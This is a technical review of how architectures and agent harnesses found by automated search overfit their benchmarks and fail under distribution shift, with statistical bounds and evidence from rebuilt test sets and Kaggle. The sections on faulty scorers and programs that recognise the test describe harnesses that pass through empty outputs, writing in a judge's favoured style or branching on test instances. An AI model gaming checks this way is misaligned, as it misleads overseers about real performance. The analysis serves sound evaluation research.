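# Overfitting of evolved AI architectures to their benchmarks, and their failure under distribution shift

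## How search picks an architecture, and what can change afterwards

Architecture search uses a computer program to design an AI system. The program proposes a design, measures how well it does on a fixed set of tasks, keeps it if it beats the best design so far, and repeats. A neural network's architecture is its layers and the connections between them. When the system is an agent built on a language model, "architecture" refers to the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The language model inside the harness is called the backbone model, and its weights (the numbers learned in training) do not change.

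A design that wins such a search may score well only because it suits those particular tasks, or that kind of task, and may do no better than the old design when the tasks change. Researchers tend to use "overfitting" for at least these two failures, and telling them apart requires checking which tasks produced each score.

### The search loop

*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, splits the process into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the search may choose from. The search strategy is the method for choosing which design to try next. Performance estimation scores each design, in the simplest version by training the network in full and testing it on data.

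*Neural Architecture Refinement* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a network as a list that gives, for each node, the operation it performs (such as a 3×3 convolution or max pooling) and the earlier nodes that feed it through skip connections, which are links that jump over layers. With 12 nodes and six candidate operations, there are about 2 × 10^9 ways to choose the operations and about 4 × 10^16 ways to choose the skip connections. Nobody can train that many networks, so an evolutionary algorithm mutates and recombines the ones that scored well, or a reinforcement-learning method trains a small controller network to generate promising designs. Most searches also reduce the computation needed for scoring by training each candidate only briefly or on about a tenth of the data. Jiang and colleagues argue that this biases the choice, because shallow networks with many skip connections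 do best early in training.

Ordinary training sets each candidate's weights on one set of data, and the search then compares architectures by their loss on another. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) describes this two-level structure and, like the rest of the field, calls the second set validation data. The name causes some confusion, because scores on this data guide the search, which makes it in effect a search set. A high "validation accuracy" in this literature is therefore what the search was maximizing, and is not an independent check on the result.

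Harness search runs the same loop with different parts. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, list four things that evolution can change in an agent: the model, its context, its tools and its architecture, by which they mean only the control flow. Harness search leaves the model alone and edits the other three. The space is close to everything that one can write in code. A language model, the proposer, takes the place of the search strategy. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used a coding agent as proposer and gave it a folder with the source code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. One iteration goes like this:

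1. The proposer looks through the folder, forms a view of why earlier harnesses failed, and writes one or more new ones.
2. A quick check discards any harness that does not fit the required interface.
3. The backbone model runs inside each remaining harness on the search set, and a scorer grades the attempts.
4. The new code, traces and scores go into the folder, and the loop starts again.

A typical run evaluated about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. The proposer never had access to test-set results, but in the most demanding setting it read a median of 82 files per iteration. A network search usually gets back one number per candidate, whereas this proposer can read what happened on each task, which gives it many more ways to fit those specific tasks.

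The acceptance rule determines when a candidate replaces the incumbent, the design that the loop currently keeps. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) uses the simplest rule, in which each round has one new candidate that replaces the incumbent only if its score is strictly higher. In the generic loop described in *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), the proposer generates several candidates per round, and whichever design has the highest average score on the search set, including the old incumbent, becomes the next incumbent. That average comes from a limited number of runs, and the agent's behavior varies between runs, so some candidates win by luck. Every round also reuses the same tasks, and earlier scores on them shape each new proposal. This adaptive reuse makes the winning score an increasingly poor guide to performance beyond those tasks.

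Gallego's candidates were GPU programs, not networks or harnesses. Programs found by the same loop are useful evidence because readers can see in the source code why they won. If a program has a fast branch for the exact problem size on which the loop timed it, and slow code for every other size, readers can tell without statistics why its speed-up doesn't carry over. They can rarely explain a network's results this way from its wiring.

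### Which tasks supply which score

The search set is the set of tasks whose scores guide the search. A validation set contains tasks that are not used to propose candidates but help decide which one to select. A held-out set comes from the same source as the search set but is not used to propose or select candidates. An out-of-distribution test uses tasks from a different source.

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses all four sets of tasks, drawn from SWE-rebench, a regularly refreshed pool of software-repair tasks from GitHub. The 110 search tasks and 50 validation tasks come from releases between January 2025 and February 2026, and the 108 held-out tasks come from the March 2026 release. All of these involve Python projects. The out-of-distribution test has 107 tasks from July 2026 in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, only 20 of them in Python. Whether the held-out tasks count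 as "same source" is a judgement, because they are newer than the search tasks, and a strict reader could call that a small shift.

VERSE's validation scores can also overstate accuracy on the test set, as Wang, Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The scores guided the search as well as determining the winner. After each round, the optimizer received its validation accuracy and the identifiers of the validation tasks that its latest edit had fixed or broken, but never their content.

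Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that earlier harness studies searched using test feedback from the same benchmarks on which they reported final scores. It is impossible to tell from such a score whether a harness is better in general or only fits those tasks.

### What can shift

Distribution shift occurs when later tasks come from a different source than the tasks used in the search. The theory was developed for prediction problems with an input X and an answer Y, and *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint probability distribution of X and Y. Credit scoring, where X is a loan application and Y is whether the borrower repays, illustrates the main kinds of shift.

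- In input shift (covariate shift), the mix of applications changes, perhaps because a lender starts to attract younger customers, but any given application is exactly as risky as before.
- In label-frequency shift (prior probability shift), defaults become more common overall, while the applications of people who default look the way they always did.
- In concept shift, the relation of input to answer changes, and the same application now carries a different risk. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as the common example.

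Input shift leaves the distribution of labels given inputs unchanged, and label-frequency shift leaves the distribution of inputs given labels unchanged. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) says this makes both fairly easy to treat mathematically. Under concept shift, neither distribution is guaranteed to stay the same. A design tuned to the old relation between inputs and labels can be confidently wrong under the new one, even when the inputs show no sign of the change.

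These categories fit agents only loosely, since an agent's task is seldom one input with one label. Xia and colleagues describe the shift they study as a move to unseen benchmarks with different task descriptions, tool interfaces or verifiers. In practice, the changes that matter are in task type (for instance, from terminal work to repairing a large code base), difficulty, available tools and the backbone model. A new backbone model is unusual because the tasks may stay the same. *HarnessCompass* (2026) ran a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 unchanged on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because a harness fitted to one model's behavior may not help another. A change of model can be treated like any other shift, provided the starting harness is also run on the new model.

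What counts as a shift also depends on how broad the original source is. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), every batch of search tasks mixes five benchmarks from different domains, so moving from one of the five to another is not a shift for that search.

### Splitting the lost gain

The gain of an evolved design is its score minus the starting design's score on the same tasks. Write G_S for the gain on the search set, G_P for the gain on fresh tasks from the same source, and G_Q for the gain after a shift. Then

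G_S − G_Q = (G_S − G_P) + (G_P − G_Q)

The loss is the sum of two differences, because G_P cancels. G_S − G_P measures overfitting to the items, the part of the gain that never carried beyond the search tasks. G_P − G_Q measures specialization to the distribution, the part that held up on fresh tasks of the same kind but disappeared when the kind changed. Here is an invented example.

| | Search set | Fresh tasks, same source | After a shift |
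| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting design | 70 | 68 | 60 |
| Evolved design | 80 | 74 | 59 |
| Gain | 10 | 6 | −1 |

The evolved design's gain over the one it replaced falls from 10 points to −1, so it ends up slightly worse. Of that 11-point drop, 4 points come from the change of items (10 − 6) and 7 from the distribution shift (6 − (−1)).

The evolved design's score drops 21 points on the new tasks, from 80 to 59. The starting design, which no search had tuned, drops 10 points on the same tasks because they are harder, so only the other 11 points have anything to do with evolution. Someone who saw only the evolved design's scores might blame the search for all 21. They could also miss a real loss on easier tasks, where the evolved design's score could rise while its advantage over the starting design vanished.

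The same pattern appears in real results. Xia and colleagues ran the Meta-Harness method on a benchmark of legal work. The resulting harness scored 93.0 on the search set and averaged 40.6 on three other benchmarks of agentic work, but the starting harness fell almost as far, from 89.4 to 39.7. The search raised scores by 3.6 points on the search set, 2.3 on held-out legal tasks and about 1 on the other benchmarks. Overfitting to the search items therefore accounts for about 1.3 points of the 52-point fall, and the further loss of gains between legal tasks and the other benchmarks accounts for about the same.

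*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) earlier made a similar distinction for image classifiers, between an adaptivity gap (from repeated tuning on one test set) and a distribution gap (from differences between the old and new images). It compared many models because one model's fall in accuracy cannot separate the two gaps. The same problem arises here if the "fresh" tasks do not come from the same source, because G_S − G_P then includes some of the effect of the shift.

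The two differences are not always positive. *OmniHarness-RSI* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2026) evaluates at three levels that correspond closely to G_S, G_P and G_Q. On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos with sound, its harness gained 7.25 points on the search set and 8.86 on the held-out set. The most likely explanation is noise, or that the held-out set has a few more questions of the kind the new harness fixes. A gain can also vanish without overspecialization. Gallego found speed-ups that vanished on a new configuration only because the starting program already ran at the hardware's limit there.

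A shortcut that runs through a whole benchmark is harder to classify. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, describe one in LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. The same stock answer option appears in 21 of the 35 search questions and is correct every time. A harness that always picks it will do well on fresh LiveMath questions, because the option appears there too. In the arithmetic above, that gain counts towards G_P, and the harness's loss on other mathematics counts as specialization. Ding and colleagues call this overfitting, while *Bad Genius* (2026) uses the term benchmark-wide shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues likewise use "architecture overfitting" for a network that fits its training task so well that it does worse on a similar one. The disagreement is only about terms, but anyone comparing results across papers has to check which loss each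 author measured.

Ding and colleagues also split G_S by cause, into shortcuts, extra computation and a remainder. Neither G_S − G_P nor G_P − G_Q will reveal the part due to extra computation. For example, a harness that runs the model ten times and takes a majority vote may gain on every set of tasks while using about ten times the computation.

### Faulty scorers

All of this assumes that the score is accurate. A design that overfits or specializes does succeed on the tasks where it scored well. In LiveMath, for example, the stock option is the right answer. But a design that exploits a faulty scorer gets a high score for bad or missing work. If a coding task's tests check only that an output file exists, an empty file passes.

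The decomposition cannot detect tricks that exploit the grader. Such a trick will usually work on fresh tasks, and also on shifted ones if the same grader marks them, so G_S, G_P and G_Q can all be large and equal while the agent has learned nothing useful. The direct check is to change the grader and keep the tasks the same. Xia and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, because a language model grades much of the legal and office work and a harness could gain by writing in the style that model rewards. They repeat the experiment on engineering design problems, where a simulation or testbench determines whether a design meets the stated constraints, and still find gains. Because this changes the tasks as well as the grader, it is indirect evidence about the legal work, but it shows that the method can produce gains without a language model as the grader.

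## Mathematical limits on reusing one test set

Even with an accurate scorer, the highest score in a search loop usually overstates performance, because it is partly due to luck. Statisticians can calculate the size of the overstatement in simple cases. When each proposal depends on earlier scores, they can at least put an upper limit on it.

### Selection from noise

Suppose k candidates are equally good, and each one's measured score is its true score plus independent noise with standard deviation s. The noise averages zero over all the candidates, but the loop picks the top one, and that candidate's noise averages up to s√(2 ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest noise term cannot exceed the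 sum of the same exponential over all k candidates, and each term of that sum averages exp(s²δ²/2). Taking logarithms, with Jensen's inequality to handle the average, gives

average of the largest noise term ≤ (ln k)/δ + s²δ/2

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln k)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln k).

If 100 candidates each have a true success rate of 65% and are scored on 89 pass-or-fail tasks, each score has a standard deviation s of √(0.65 × 0.35/89), or about 5 percentage points. The formula puts a ceiling of about 15 points on how far the best score will exceed 65% on average, and the exact Gaussian average is about 13. A search in which nothing improved would therefore typically report a winner at about 78%.

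| Equally good candidates | Ceiling from the formula (points) | Exact average (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 15.3 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 16.4 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 4 points. The number of tasks has a stronger effect, and using four times as many would halve every number in the table.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models this case. If candidates' true quality has standard deviation t and each one's own noise has standard deviation e, the winner's score overstates its quality by e²/√(t² + e²) times the average maximum of k standard Gaussian draws (about 2.5 for k = 100). With t and e both at 5 points, the best of 100 leads the average candidate by about 18 points, and half of that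 lead is real.

The acceptance rule also selects for lucky measurements, even when the loop tests one candidate at a time. A candidate that is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent, measured with 5 points of noise, will score higher than the incumbent about one time in six. In those cases, by Hu and Tang's calculation, its measured gain overstates its true gain by about 1.5 times the noise, or 7.6 points. A loop whose proposals are mostly harmful will therefore log a series of measured gains, many of them false.

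### Scoring every candidate on the same tasks

The 13-point figure assumes that each candidate's noise is independent, which would be roughly true if each candidate were tested on its own fresh set of 89 tasks. But search loops normally test all candidates on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking doesn't change.

The noise in each score has a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each candidate. The shared part shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. If the starting design ran on the same tasks, its score shifts by that amount too, so the shared part cancels out of the measured gain. Only the individual part can make one candidate look better than another by luck. If the noise of any two candidates has correlation ρ, the individual part has standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), and the winner's advantage from luck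 shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ).

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar real candidates are. They ran DARTS, a neural architecture search method, on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark and compared its 20 highest-scoring networks. These averaged 96.9% accuracy, so two of them with independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on about 94% of images. The actual figure was 97.6%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, the 13 points in the example above would fall to about 8.

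A test set can also be used to score more classifiers reliably when the classifiers are similar. For 50,000 ImageNet images, the standard calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of 257,397 classifiers, fixed in advance, will all be within one percentage point of their true values. Accounting for the similarity of 66 published classifiers raises that number about fourfold. For the DARTS networks, the corresponding factor was 10 to 12.

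Agents benefit less, because a harness's score also varies from run to run and candidates don't share that noise. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), three accepted harnesses scored 31.6%, 32.7% and 32.3% when they were selected, but 28.2%, 28.8% and 30.5% when measured again.

### When proposals depend on earlier scores

So far the candidates could all have existed before anyone drew the tasks, so a simple argument covers all of them at once. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of n independent task scores is far from its true value. The union bound says that the chance of at least one such error is at most the sum of the separate chances. Together they show that the probability of any of k candidates' average scores being off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For 100 candidates on 89 tasks, all the averages are within 22 points of their true values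 with 95% confidence. For a million candidates, the margin is only 31 points.

A search loop breaks the premise, because it writes later candidates in response to earlier scores on the same tasks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show the damage with an attack on a machine-learning contest whose entrants must guess hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses and note each list's score.
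2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, submit the majority answer of the lists that remain.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance on these test items, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k random lists and n hidden labels, the vote's score exceeds 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), while the best single list exceeds it by order √((ln k)/n). When k and n are both 4,000, a normal approximation gives about 71% for the vote and about 53% for the best single list. On new items, both would be right half the time. Only the last submission used earlier scores, so one adaptive step is enough to cause this overfitting.

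In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) study how many questions an analyst can reliably answer from one sample of n items. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, plain averages over the sample are reliable for a number of questions exponential in n. If each question may depend on earlier answers, they are reliable for only about n questions. Adding a little random noise to every answer raises this limit to roughly n² with a practical algorithm, because the noise hides the quirks of the particular sample. Thresholdout, a later holdout method, uses the same idea.

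Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can use a sample of n items to answer more than about n³ adaptive questions accurately. In their proof, an analyst asks questions in rounds of about n². Each round identifies one item of the hidden sample using a fingerprinting code, a tool invented to trace pirated digital content. Once the analyst knows nearly all the items, they can easily find a question whose answer on the sample is badly wrong. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to about n², which nearly matches what the noisy method achieves.

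For architecture search, the √(k/n) growth matters more than these hardness results. The analyst in the hardness proof knows the distribution the items come from and is trying to break the test, and few search loops run anything like n² rounds. The √(k/n) growth can already be large when the number of rounds is similar to the number of tasks.

### Counting what the feedback could reveal

Gallego applies this theory to a search loop. The N test instances are drawn independently from one source, and scores span a range B (100 points on a percentage scale). The proposer receives k bits of feedback in total, where one bit is a single yes or no. Gallego derives in four steps how far the winner's measured score can exceed its true average over the source.

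1. Take one program written before anyone draws the test instances. By Hoeffding's inequality, its measured score exceeds its true score by more than r with probability at most exp(−2Nr²/B²).
2. Fix the proposer's private randomness. What it writes next now depends only on the feedback so far, so one can draw a tree of every program it would write after every possible sequence of feedback. With k bits the tree holds at most 2^(k+1) programs, counting the starting one. The whole tree exists, on paper, before the test instances do.
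3. Apply the union bound to the tree. The chance that any program in it is overrated by more than r is at most 2^(k+1)·exp(−2Nr²/B²).
4. Set that chance equal to an acceptable failure probability β and solve for r:

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2N))

A real run follows one path through the tree, so the winner is one of the programs already covered. Averaging over the private randomness then removes the restriction in step 2. The argument holds regardless of the proposer's ability or intent.

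Gallego's loops scored each program on three configurations (settings of the problem, such as its size), so N = 3. Ten rounds of accept-or-reject feedback make k = 10. With β = 0.05, r is about 1.33B. A score can't be wrong by more than its whole range, B, so the formula guarantees nothing. Limiting the error to a tenth of that range over the same ten rounds would take about 530 configurations.

The loops actually returned three 64-bit numbers per round, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which would require about 67,000 configurations. This estimate is pessimistic because the formula counts every bit, even though most of the digits in a timing carry no useful information.

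The length of the program doesn't affect the bound, because the tree grows with the feedback. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for VERSE, where the validation error depends on how many different messages the optimizer could have received, not on how much code it writes. This makes such bounds useful for harnesses, which can run to thousands of lines. However, detailed feedback weakens the guarantee. If the proposer is shown which of 50 validation tasks its latest edit changed, that message carries up to 50 bits, and by Gallego's formula a single such message raises r to 62 points.

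Accept-or-reject feedback reveals less about the test set than its bit count suggests, because most rounds end in rejection. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count only the decision histories that fit the number of acceptances so far. With one candidate per round and three acceptances in the first 19 rounds, there are 969 possible histories, against 524,288 possible strings of 19 bits. Their acceptance rule divides one error allowance among all the comparisons that could arise, so it accounts for picking the best of several candidates, testing in many rounds, and adapting to past decisions. The proposer must learn nothing from the test set except which candidates passed.

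Even so, the rule requires many tasks. Sun and colleagues give the smallest true improvement it can reliably detect as √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n), where n is the number of tasks, d is the fraction of tasks on which the candidate and incumbent have different outcomes, and δ is the share of the error allowance left for that comparison. In round 20 of the example, with d = 0.2 and an overall error rate of 5%, detecting a 5-point improvement takes about 3,100 tasks. With 89 tasks, the smallest detectable improvement is about 30 points, but the two designs' scores can differ by at most 20.

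Some acceptance rules avoid this limit by assuming a bound on the bias from reuse. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) require stronger evidence from tasks that an earlier round may already have used. The user chooses the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if the real bias from reuse stays within it.

### Programs that recognize the test

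Gallego constructs a proposer that reaches this upper limit up to a constant factor, which shows that the limit has the right order of growth.

The construction assumes that a program can sort test instances into m equally likely types, and that for any choice of types there is a program that scores σ above a base level on some, σ below it on others, and at the base level on the rest. The proposer pairs up the types. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on the first type and badly on the second, and asks whether this program beats a plain one. The answer shows which of the two types is more common in the test set. The final program favors the more common type in every pair.

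Its true score is exactly the base level, because the two types in each pair are equally likely and its gain on one cancels its loss on the other. Its measured score exceeds the base level by at least (σ/8)√(m/N) on average, provided there are at least four test instances per type. The attack uses k = m/2 one-bit answers, so the inflation grows as √(k/N), like the upper limit.

For 48 test instances of 12 types, six yes-or-no answers are enough. If σ is half the score range, the theorem guarantees an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and Gallego's simulation gives about 14. The upper limit for the same case is 29 points at 95% confidence.

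How realistic the assumption is depends on what the loop evolves. A program that receives its problem size as an input can branch on that size, as some of Gallego's GPU programs did. A harness can inspect the text of a task, so it could in principle branch on that text. The assumption looks much less realistic when the search varies only a neural network's layers and connections, because choosing an architecture to favor particular test images would be a very indirect way of recognizing them.

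Gallego also proves a partial converse. If a program can give special treatment to at most L individually named values, and no value has probability above q, its average inflation on N test instances is at most 2σL√(q/N). Naming values works when there are few possible values, as with the standard moduli used in one family of encryption schemes, but not when the test draws a problem size from 100,000 equally likely ones. With L = 128 and N = 2,048, the limit for those 100,000 sizes is 0.018σ, while a simulated attack on a test with only 128 possible values gains about 0.14σ.

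This protection applies only when a program branches on named values. A program can also branch on a range, such as "sizes below 5,000", and ranges can split even a huge menu of values into a few equally likely types. In one simulation with 25,600 possible values, sorting them into ranges produced more than 40 times as much inflation as naming them individually. A design that suits the overall statistics of the test data may not need to recognize anything, and the converse doesn't cover that case either.

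### How far real loops fall below the worst case

Hu and Tang's experiments can be compared directly with the formula. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four candidates per round, and each run reused one search set. The failure examples shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the search set influenced its rewrites only through which candidate, if any, was accepted. Each round therefore had five possible outcomes, or about 46 bits over the run. Gallego's formula gives r = 106 points for a search set of 16 items and 26 points for one of 256.

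When Hu and Tang scored the final instructions on 600 held-out items, they found that the search-set scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. These are averages for ordinary proposers, while r is a 95% guarantee against every proposer, so r should be larger. A large or vacuous r is therefore poor evidence that a particular score is badly inflated. Still, the inflation measured with 16 items would cancel most of the gains that harness papers report.

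The simpler theory of selection from noise predicted overstatement in the early rounds quite well. With 16 items, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for instructions accepted in the first round, before any reuse, and the observed average was 9.1. Its predictions for individual tasks were sometimes off by several points. In later rounds, instructions that replaced an already selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 that the theory predicts for fresh test sets.

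Hu and Tang suggest a mechanism they call lock-in. An incumbent that won partly by luck has an inflated score, which challengers must then beat. This makes both false and real gains harder to accept. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* describes a severe case in which one lucky acceptance raised the score to beat so much that the loop rejected the next eight candidates, all of which scored within noise of it.

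Blum and Hardt offer a related reason why plain keep-the-best loops do less harm than their attack. Each new record makes the next one harder to set by chance. Among 100 equally good candidates with independent scores, only about five would set a new record when they appeared. A proposer that learns only about new records therefore has little information to exploit. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements, relies on the same principle. Many current harness loops lose this protection because their proposers can read the score and trace of every failed attempt.

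### Tasks from a different source

Every guarantee above concerns fresh tasks from the same source as the test set. The guarantees limit how far G_S can exceed G_P but place no bound on G_Q. A loop could meet Sun and colleagues' standard every time it accepts a change and still produce a harness that does worse than the starting one on another benchmark.

The best-known bound for distribution shift comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Let S be the source of the original data, T the source of the later data, and H the set of classifiers under consideration. For every classifier h in H,

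error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + D + λ

Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T. D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in H. (Ben-David and colleagues define their divergence as 2D and put half of it in the bound.) λ is the lowest total error, on S plus on T, that any single classifier in H can achieve.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. On T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. This rate differs between T and S by at most D. On S, it is at most the error of h plus the error of h*. The error of h on T is therefore at most its error on S, plus D, plus λ, which is the sum of the errors of h* on S and T.

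If a hypothetical classifier has 20% error on S, with D = 25 points and λ = 10 points, the bound allows up to 55% error on T. The actual error could still be 20% or lower.

The last two terms both make this bound hard to apply to an evolved design. In favorable cases, one can estimate D without labels by training a classifier to tell examples of S from examples of T. Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure partly because a more obvious one, the largest difference in probability that S and T give to any event, can't be estimated accurately from finite samples. But their method requires a set H of limited complexity, and harness search draws from nearly everything one can write in code. If H contains two programs that agree on every task from the old benchmark and disagree on every task from the new one, D reaches its maximum of 100 points and the bound no longer rules out any error rate.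 A program can make this happen just by recognizing the benchmark, which is much the same ability that Gallego's attack relies on.

λ is harder still. Estimating it takes correct answers for the new tasks and a search through all of H for the design that does best on both sources. Anyone who had those answers could measure the evolved design on the new tasks directly. Concept shift also makes λ large, since no design can be right on both sources at once. In that case, as Ben-David and colleagues note, training on the old source alone gives no hope of finding a good classifier for the new one.

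Finally, the bound limits the error of a single design rather than its gain over another. An evolved harness and its starting harness could both be well within the bound, and their ranking could still reverse on the new tasks.

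## Rebuilt test sets and contest records

Image classifiers and data-science contest entries have overfitted to their test items much less than worst-case theory allows. The theory suggests that a benchmark should become unreliable once thousands of researchers have tuned models on it. The evidence comes from second test sets built by the same method as the originals, and from comparisons between contest scores that entrants could see and scores they could not. Language models have a worse record, but repeated use of a test set is only one of the reasons.

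### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are sets of labeled images that researchers had used to compare classifiers for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For the first, CIFAR-10.1, they drew 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind CIFAR-10, and matched the original mix of keywords within each class. For the second, ImageNetV2, they gathered Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals, paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the intended object, and kept 10,000 of them. They then ran existing models on the old and new test sets.

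Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error is only about one point in either direction, too small to explain these drops. But the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Fall (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
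| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |

On the rebuilt test sets, the best CIFAR-10 network's lead over random features grew from 12.8 points to 22.4, and ResNet-152's lead over AlexNet grew from 21.8 to 23.0. Overfitting to the original test images should have shrunk these leads, because later models came out of more rounds of tuning on those images and would have fallen further on new ones. A simpler explanation is that the new images are somewhat harder for every model.

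Recht and colleagues offer a small model of how this could happen. Give each image a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to an accuracy puts it on a probit scale. On that scale, raising the average difficulty μ lowers every classifier's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The CIFAR-10 models in the table fit this well, with both falling by about 0.45. On ImageNet, AlexNet falls by 0.31 and ResNet-152 by 0.34. The growing leads in percentage points are therefore mostly a ceiling effect, because the same probit drop removes fewer percentage points from a model near 100%. It is safer to conclude only that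 the leads held up, which already counts against serious overfitting.

Another experiment showed how much scores depend on the choice of images. At least ten workers judged each candidate photograph, and the researchers recorded its selection rate, the fraction of workers who selected it for its class. They then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on a set requiring a selection rate of at least 70%, and 11.8 points lower on a set matching the original selection rates. Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points among correctly labeled images from one source. Selection rate does not fully explain the fall, because the set with the largest fall is also the one that best matches the original on that measure (0.73 against 0.71). Some other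 difference must make its images harder, and Recht and colleagues suspect small variations in how people labeled them.

They also describe a kind of overfitting that their data cannot rule out. Any amount of tuning on a test set may inflate a model's score on that set by a roughly fixed amount. All the published models would then drop by about the same amount on a new test set and keep their order. The loss would cancel in a comparison between two tuned models, but an automated search often starts from a design that nobody has tuned on the search set, so part of its measured gain over that design would disappear on new data.

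### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner test of overfitting because it normally splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants submit predictions for both parts but see only their public score until the contest ends, when the private score decides the winner. The random split rules out distribution shift between the parts, so public scores consistently higher than private ones are a sign of overfitting to the public items.

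In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, and in 33 of these the trend line was close to the line where the two scores are equal. They also examined the top 10% of submissions in the four contests with the most submissions, since the leaders have usually tuned the most. Two of these contests showed no visible gap. In the other two, the scores differed by about one point, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

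Five of the 34 contests had large gaps. In one, the split was not truly random. In another, about 4,000 test items came from only seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. The third contest had 90 public items, and the last two had private sets of 209 and 100 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

Their most sensitive check found signs of mild overfitting. They calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as the observed ones, and found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. The calculation treats submissions as independent, which they are not, and with 200,000 test items even a trivial gap is statistically detectable. Some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to change which entries were good.

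Newer and smaller records are harder to interpret. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together over time, though with considerable variation. On the document-search leaderboard in *MS MARCO* (2021), the top public entry would rank third or fourth on average on a private set. The private set has only 45 queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so noise could easily explain the difference in rank.

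Contest leaderboards can still be easy to overfit. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an efficient method that uses the public score to choose the input features for a simple regression model. Kaggle entrants had little reason to do this, because the private ranking decided who won.

### Why the damage was small

Keeping only clear improvements protects against overfitting. Recht and colleagues suggest that researchers are also protected because they try a narrower range of models than the theory assumes. Standard training on one fixed training set can produce only so many different classifiers.

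Mania and colleagues found that pairs of classifiers, drawn from 66 published ImageNet models, were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so almost a third of the test set had no effect on their ranking. Real progress is still possible despite this similarity, since two classifiers that agree on 85% of images can differ by as much as 15 points in accuracy.

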